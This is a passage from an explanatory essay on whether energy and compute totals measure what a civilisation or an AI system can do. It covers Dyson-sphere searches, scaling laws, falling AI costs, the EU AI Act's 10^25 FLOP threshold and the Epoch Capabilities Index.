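Even without this objection, the hypothesis would require nearly every civilisation to be patient. A civilisation that valued the present, or feared that rivals would take its resources, would use energy now and be visible. The sleepers would have to prevent others from using energy early, which would itself take some activity.

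### What the searches imply for humanity

The null result gives some reason to doubt that humanity will reach Type III. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that technological species are common or extremely rare and, independently, even odds that they usually or never expand across their galaxies. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%. The surveys rule out the combination in which such species are common and usually expand. Species usually expand in only one of the remaining three, so the probability that they do falls from one-half to one-third.

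The chance that technological species usually expand could fall much further under the self-indication assumption, a principle that gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If the "common" hypothesis implies a million times as many technological species as the "rare" one, it gets a million times the weight. The surveys allow common species only if they never expand, so the chance that species usually expand would fall to about one in a million. Philosophers disagree about the principle, so it would be unwise to base a forecast on it.

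The searches provide almost no evidence about Type I civilisations. A civilisation using 10^16 watts on a planet around a Sun-like star would add less than a ten-billionth of the star's output as waste heat, far too little for either survey to detect. The galaxy could contain many such civilisations, so the absence of visible Dyson spheres is no reason to reject forecasts that AI and robots will bring humanity to Type I within decades.

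## Do energy and compute totals show what a civilisation or an AI system can do?

Energy and compute limit what a civilisation or an AI system can do, but their totals are poor measures of capability. People who treat these totals as evidence of capability may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that more energy or compute allows a society or a developer to do more. A stronger claim is that people can predict capability from the total. The strongest is that the total measures capability, so two systems with equal totals would be equally capable, and the one with more would always be ahead.

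### What a total permits

The claim that energy totals show what is possible is strongest for physical tasks with a known minimum energy. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules, however efficient the machinery is. Supplying that would take about 3 billion years at humanity's present power and five hours at Type II power.

Mental work has no such known minimum. Nobody knows how little compute would be enough to prove a given theorem or design a given drug, and estimates of the compute needed to match a brain's performance span four orders of magnitude. A low compute total is therefore weak evidence that a civilisation or an AI system cannot do a task.

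A larger total also helps only if the resource was scarce. Data centres use less than 1% of humanity's energy, and their builders would still be short of memory chips if the world's energy supply doubled.

### Predicting performance from compute

The best evidence that compute predicts capability comes from scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held it back, the loss L fell steadily with training compute C:

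L ∝ C^(−0.05).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%, and that some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

Such predictions assume that the method stays the same. Models trained with about the same compute can differ in capability if they are trained differently. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two such models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Chinchilla had only 70 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

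The arrival of reasoning models similarly raised the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's capability index from 6 to 14 points a year, while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. If all the improvement is attributed to training compute, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 9 points before reasoning models and about 20 after.

Capability rose with compute under both methods, so compute is still a sensible starting point for forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also says algorithms and data are important. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so some of the progress credited to algorithms may depend on compute.

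### Energy and economic output

Energy use and economic output have risen together for two centuries, but output has risen faster. World energy use has grown about 28-fold since 1800, while output has grown roughly a hundredfold by common estimates. Energy use was a good guide to the direction of economic growth, but a forecast that output would grow only as fast as energy use would have put today's economy at little more than a quarter of its actual size.

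The world's economic output is still growing faster than its energy use. Energy supply grew by 15% between 2015 and 2025. At its recent average of 3% a year, output would have grown by 34% over the same period, so each unit would have needed about 15% less energy by the end. Some economies have grown while using less energy. Britain's output is more than three-quarters higher than in 1990 and its energy use is over a fifth lower, although part of the saving comes from importing goods whose production uses energy abroad.

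The shared rise in energy use and wealth also doesn't show which caused the other. Cheap energy lets factories produce more, but richer people also use more energy because they buy larger houses and more flights.

It is uncertain how long output can keep growing faster than energy use. If energy use stayed flat while output grew by 3% a year, then in about 235 years each unit of output would have to use a thousandth of the energy it uses today. Such a reduction is easy to imagine for software but not for steel or food.

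### The same performance for less

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance is falling much faster than the energy used per unit of economic output. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

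In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about 725 times less. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year.

OpenAI's autumn 2026 releases achieved similar test scores at lower cost. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, cost $3.26 per task on a set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower at $0.72 per task, according to the firm's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

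Lower prices don't always mean less compute. Each year, chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar, and better algorithms make the same training compute 1.7 to 2.5 times as effective. If both gains reduced running costs by the same factors, those costs would fall 2.5- to 3.7-fold a year, well short of the 13-fold fall in prices. The rest must have other causes, such as smaller models, better software for running them and thinner profit margins.

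Some of the falls in cost per task are price cuts. GPT-6 Sol cost 47% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had also halved the price per unit of text. Prices can also rise. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score at 2.5 times the price per unit of text. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article adds that AI companies are making losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in costs.

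The rate at which prices fall also varies widely, with earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Even if prices fell only 3-fold a year, the price of one answer today would buy 27 equally good answers in three years. Spending in different years is therefore a poor guide to capability unless it is adjusted for falling prices. Effective compute is meant to make a similar adjustment for training.

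### Compute used after training

Training totals leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several effort settings, which control how much computing it does before it answers. Scores and costs differ between settings, even though the training total is the same.

Counting FLOP/s doesn't fully measure this work either. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, and it may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI therefore also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that basis, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

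### Who has the resource, and what is it for?

National totals don't show whether anyone can use the whole amount at once. Suppose one country has 10% of the world's AI compute, divided equally among 50 companies, and another has 3%, all in one company. That single company has 15 times as much compute as each of the 50 and can train a model that none of them could.

The location of computing capacity matters for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. China would need about 14 such sites to match it, and a training run spread across them would have to move large amounts of data over long distances.

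Totals also don't show what the energy or computing capacity is used for. A country that moved a tenth of its energy from heating homes to fighting a war would have the same K, and a company that moved its chips from recommending videos to training AI would have the same FLOP/s.

### The European Union's compute threshold

Despite these weaknesses, lawmakers use training compute to decide which AI models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says companies must notify it when they know they are developing such a model. They must also assess and reduce the risks.

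Compute is useful for judging an AI model's capabilities partly because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, while some abilities become clear only after people start using the model. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total includes compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release.

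The Act uses this total only as a first filter. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, taking into account their data, users, autonomy and access to tools. A company whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. If a company makes a smaller version of a large model, the original's compute counts under the guidelines when deciding whether the general-purpose rules apply.

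The threshold can still miss capable models:

- If algorithms become 1.7 to 2.5 times as effective each year, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needs only 6 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 in 2026.
- Extra computing at run time can partly replace training, as in the GATE model, so a model below the threshold can perform like one above it.
- A Commission spokesman told Pinsent Masons' legal news service in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".
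- The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. LexisNexis lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2 among those that have passed it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded it about 50-fold. A gigawatt data centre can now perform 10^25 FLOP in three to five hours.

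Raising the threshold would exclude more of these ordinary models but would also miss more of the efficient ones. The best level depends on the law's purpose. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises as those models advance. But a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, and a threshold meant to catch such models would have to fall as algorithms improve.

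A single compute threshold may not suit every field. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological progress makes this necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months.

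The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### Would an advanced society want more energy?

Ranking civilisations by energy use is also a problem because an advanced society might not want more energy. In 2006, Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who had earlier proposed the star-sized Matrioshka brain, suggested that such a society might choose to optimise its research, technology and daily life instead of expanding.

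In his later review, Ćirković illustrates the idea with a scenario from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which people live as software in small, extremely efficient computers. They could carry out vast engineering projects but see no reason to.

The Kardashev scale would give a society of digital people a very low rating. Suppose it has ten billion of them, each needing 10^15 FLOP/s, and its computers reach the room-temperature limit on efficiency, about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. Together they would need 29 million watts, about as much as the supercomputer El Capitan, which gives a Kardashev rating (K) of 0.15. Even if the computers were 10,000 times less efficient, K would be only 0.55.

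Zoltán Galántai, of the Technical University of Budapest, rejects energy as the yardstick altogether. Centauri Dreams' *The End of Super-Civilizations* (2007) summarises his view that expecting vast energy use may be typical of a young technological society, which imagines the future as a larger version of its own present. He ranks civilisations by the disasters they could survive:

| Galántai's type | What could still destroy the civilisation |
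|---|---|
| I | A local disaster, such as the loss of its forests |
| II | A regional disaster, such as a supervolcano or an ice age |
| III | A global disaster, such as a large asteroid impact |
| IV | A nearby supernova, even after it has settled its planetary system |
| V | Almost no single event, because it has spread among the stars |

Humanity is probably at Type III on Galántai's scale. If the space settlements in Haqq-Misra and colleagues' Golden Age scenario could survive without the Earth, humanity would reach Type IV, but its K would rise only from 0.73 to 0.74.

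Ćirković replies that astronomers could hardly observe a civilisation's resilience from a distance, and that becoming more resilient means spreading through space and using more resources. The first point explains why energy use is helpful in a search, but doesn't show that energy use measures what a civilisation can do. The second is stronger, because any goal pursued on a large enough scale needs energy. Once the digital society's computers reached their efficiency limit, it would need more power to support more people, unless it used reversible computing. With Type I power, it could support about 350 million times as many.

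However, a society content with ten billion people would have little use for that power. Its low K would show that it used little energy, but not whether it was unable to use more or didn't want to.

A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article argues that if two societies use energy equally efficiently, the one that uses more is generally more capable. This is plausible, and scaling laws depend on a similar condition. The reader also warns that a society with more concentrated energy could conquer one whose energy is less concentrated, as 168 Spaniards conquered the Incas. But that example is evidence against judging capability by total energy use. The Inca empire had roughly ten million people, so it must have used tens of thousands of times as much energy as the Spaniards, who had steel weapons and horses.

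### Testing AI capability directly

With AI, researchers can test what a system does instead of inferring it from resources. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale using their scores on many benchmarks, nearly 40 of them when it began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

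expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. Education researchers use the same method to compare students who sat different exams.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has an α of 0.21, and WeirdML has an α of 0.08.

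| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model with an ECI of 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score for a model with an ECI of 150 | 72% | 59% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top models score too highly for the test to separate them.

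Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. The 20-point gap between these two models does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The index uses no compute data, so researchers can compare it with compute without assuming a link in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this approach to estimate how fast algorithms improve and to detect sudden accelerations, which automated AI research might cause. Researchers can also use the index to rate models whose developers keep training compute secret.

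A high score still doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A single number also hides strengths and weaknesses. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four separate scales. Even successive versions of one model can improve unevenly. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor overall but 3 points lower on coding.

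Benchmark scores are also harder to compare over time than physical totals. A joule is the same in any year, and so is a FLOP if the precision of the arithmetic stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), by contrast, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because leading models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the version of the index in use at the start of that month and about 57 on November's version.

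Nobody can give a whole civilisation a benchmark test. The closest equivalent is Morris's index of social development, but before industrialisation most of a society's score on the index came from its energy use.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Most suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Could astronomers detect a civilisation's waste heat? | Total power and the temperature of the waste heat | Its abilities and aims |
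| Does a society have enough energy for a task with a known minimum? | Total power and the time available | Whether it has the technology |
| How much energy supports each person's way of life? | Energy use per person | Efficiency and inequality |
| How much computing could a society do? | Power × share used for computing × computing efficiency | Whether it has the chips and a use for them |
| How large a model could a developer train? | Compute it can use in one training run | The quality of its methods and data |
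| How well would a larger model trained by the same method predict text? | Training compute and a scaling law | Changes in method and practical usefulness |
| Which new models should regulators examine first? | Training compute, followed by tests | Efficient models below the threshold |
| Which AI model is more capable overall? | ECI or a similar index | Particular strengths and weaknesses |
| Can an AI model do a particular job? | A trial on real examples of the work | Performance on other jobs |
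| What would the work cost? | Cost per task completed and checked | Future price changes |
| Could a civilisation survive a disaster? | Galántai's scale | How much it could build or compute |
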